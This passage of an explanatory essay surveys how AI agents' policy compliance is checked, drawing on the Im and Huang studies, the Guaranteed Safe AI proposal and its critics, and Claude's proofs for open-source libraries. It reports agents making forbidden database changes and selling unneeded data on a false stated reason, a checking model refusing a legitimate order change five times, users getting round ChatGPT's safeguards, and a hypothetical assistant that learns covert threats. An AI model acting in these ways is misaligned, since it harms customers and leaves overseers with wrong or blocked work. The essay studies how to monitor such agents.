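To measure how well any of these guards works, someone has to determine which actions broke the policy. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared several ways of doing this on 2,160 airline and retail conversations from τ²-bench. Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy for one LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

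Im and a colleague also labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11 of these, the agent had changed the database when it should have refused. In one, it cancelled a reservation against the policy, and the judge passed the conversation because it ended so politely.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Correct conversations failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, full transcript | 10 | 1 |
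| GPT-4.1 mini, full transcript and policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full transcript | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full transcript and policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule-based check | 0 | 2 |

The rule-based check compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one happened. The first fact comes from the benchmark's answer key, so the check's success is weaker evidence for rules than it looks. A company could write down in advance that a question about baggage should never change a booking, but it could hardly do this for every request to an assistant that also writes code. The check also doesn't cover what the change was. It caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which annotators found that the agent got the decision to change data wrong. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

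People also had trouble judging policy compliance. After agreeing on a common criterion, the two annotators gave the same answer in 74.2% of conversations. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was 0.306 on a scale where 1 is perfect. None of the evaluators matched the final compliance labels better than a rule that always answers "compliant". When people disagree this much about what complies, nobody can measure a gate's false approvals precisely. Im suggests turning each policy clause into a condition that a program can check against individual events, and separating out the parts that are open to interpretation.

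Im also tested gates in which a language model checked each change, and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In one case, the model refused a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it saw no proof that the order was still pending. The order record showed the status at character 950, but the software passed on only the first 800 characters. Language models, like deductive reasoners, can reach wrong verdicts when they are given incomplete facts.

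Different checks also catch different failures. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, applied several checks to 456 telecom conversations from the same benchmark. The benchmark's scoring flagged 231, and adding a rule checker raised the total to 391. Two more methods, including one that checked whether the agent's information supported its actions, raised it to 407. In one conversation, an agent read twice that a customer had data left, said so, and then sold the customer more data, giving as its reason that the data had run out. Huang warns that the 49 unflagged conversations are not proven compliant.

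Huang also proves that checkers with more information face the same kind of limit as a gate that has access only to the command. For example, a gate can enforce a rule against restoring any line whose contract is recorded as ended, but a line whose contract has ended could still be restored if the record is out of date.

### Can anyone specify what is safe?

Some researchers want to use proofs to control AI systems far more capable than a booking assistant. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. They consider testing alone inadequate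 for dangerous systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

A refund gate needs hardly any world model because its rules concern the command itself, but a rule against harming people needs a model that predicts what an action will do to them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge how hard this is. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases of harm.

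A measurable substitute for harm may also become unreliable once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the consulting firm defined threats by counting hostile words, an assistant trained to get suppliers to deliver faster could learn to threaten them without using hostile words.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a popular software-testing tool, objects that this approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend that effort working out what could go wrong. The speaker also criticizes a related proposal that machines for making DNA be required to prove their products safe for humans. Biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so the speaker estimates that such proofs are a thousand years of progress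 away. The talk still recommends formally verified software as one safety measure among several.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such doubts in three ways. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee proven for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

```
(1 - ε)^n
```

With a 1% chance of error per step, a guarantee over 50 steps holds with a probability of at least 60.5%. Even small errors in the model therefore make a proof much less useful over many steps.

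They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model these are at least explicit. That makes the assumptions easier to criticise, though no more likely to be true.

The boldest reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But people might not be able to inspect those models, and the researchers themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest instead listing a range of possible human reactions and requiring safety for all of them. For the assistant's emails, that range would include a supplier who reacts badly to any message, so a strict verifier might never let the assistant write to anyone.

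The critics have the better case on open-ended harm, though the two sides are closer on narrow properties. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with tasks such as making computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. They also note that designers can specify that a self-driving car must not collide with anything, even if they cannot specify what its camera software should recognise as a pedestrian.

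### Proofs for 123 software libraries

AI has recently made narrow proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof. In the process, it found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

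*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a small, reliable program checks every proof. If a model makes up a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs, so each library already had test programs. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests, which try only some inputs, into proofs that cover every input up to a set limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the 239 tested programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, within a mathematical model of a particular processor type and the Linux operating system.

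This is strong evidence that the effort of proving is no longer the main obstacle for properties of this kind. The property was also unusually easy to choose. A crash is unwelcome in almost any program, so nobody had to decide what each library was supposed to do. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, so the assistant's booking software could have such a proof and still book the wrong day.

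In rule checking, cheaper proofs mainly help ensure that the reasoner is correct, which was already the strongest part of the method. More companies could afford a gate with a proof like LEANGUARD's, but the proof would not establish whether an email is a threat or whether a company's manual should allow ferries.

AI may also help choose properties. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ. For instance, it could show the consulting firm that one draft of its travel rules allows both the ferry and the motorboat while another forbids both. Someone at the firm would then have to decide which crossings staff may take.
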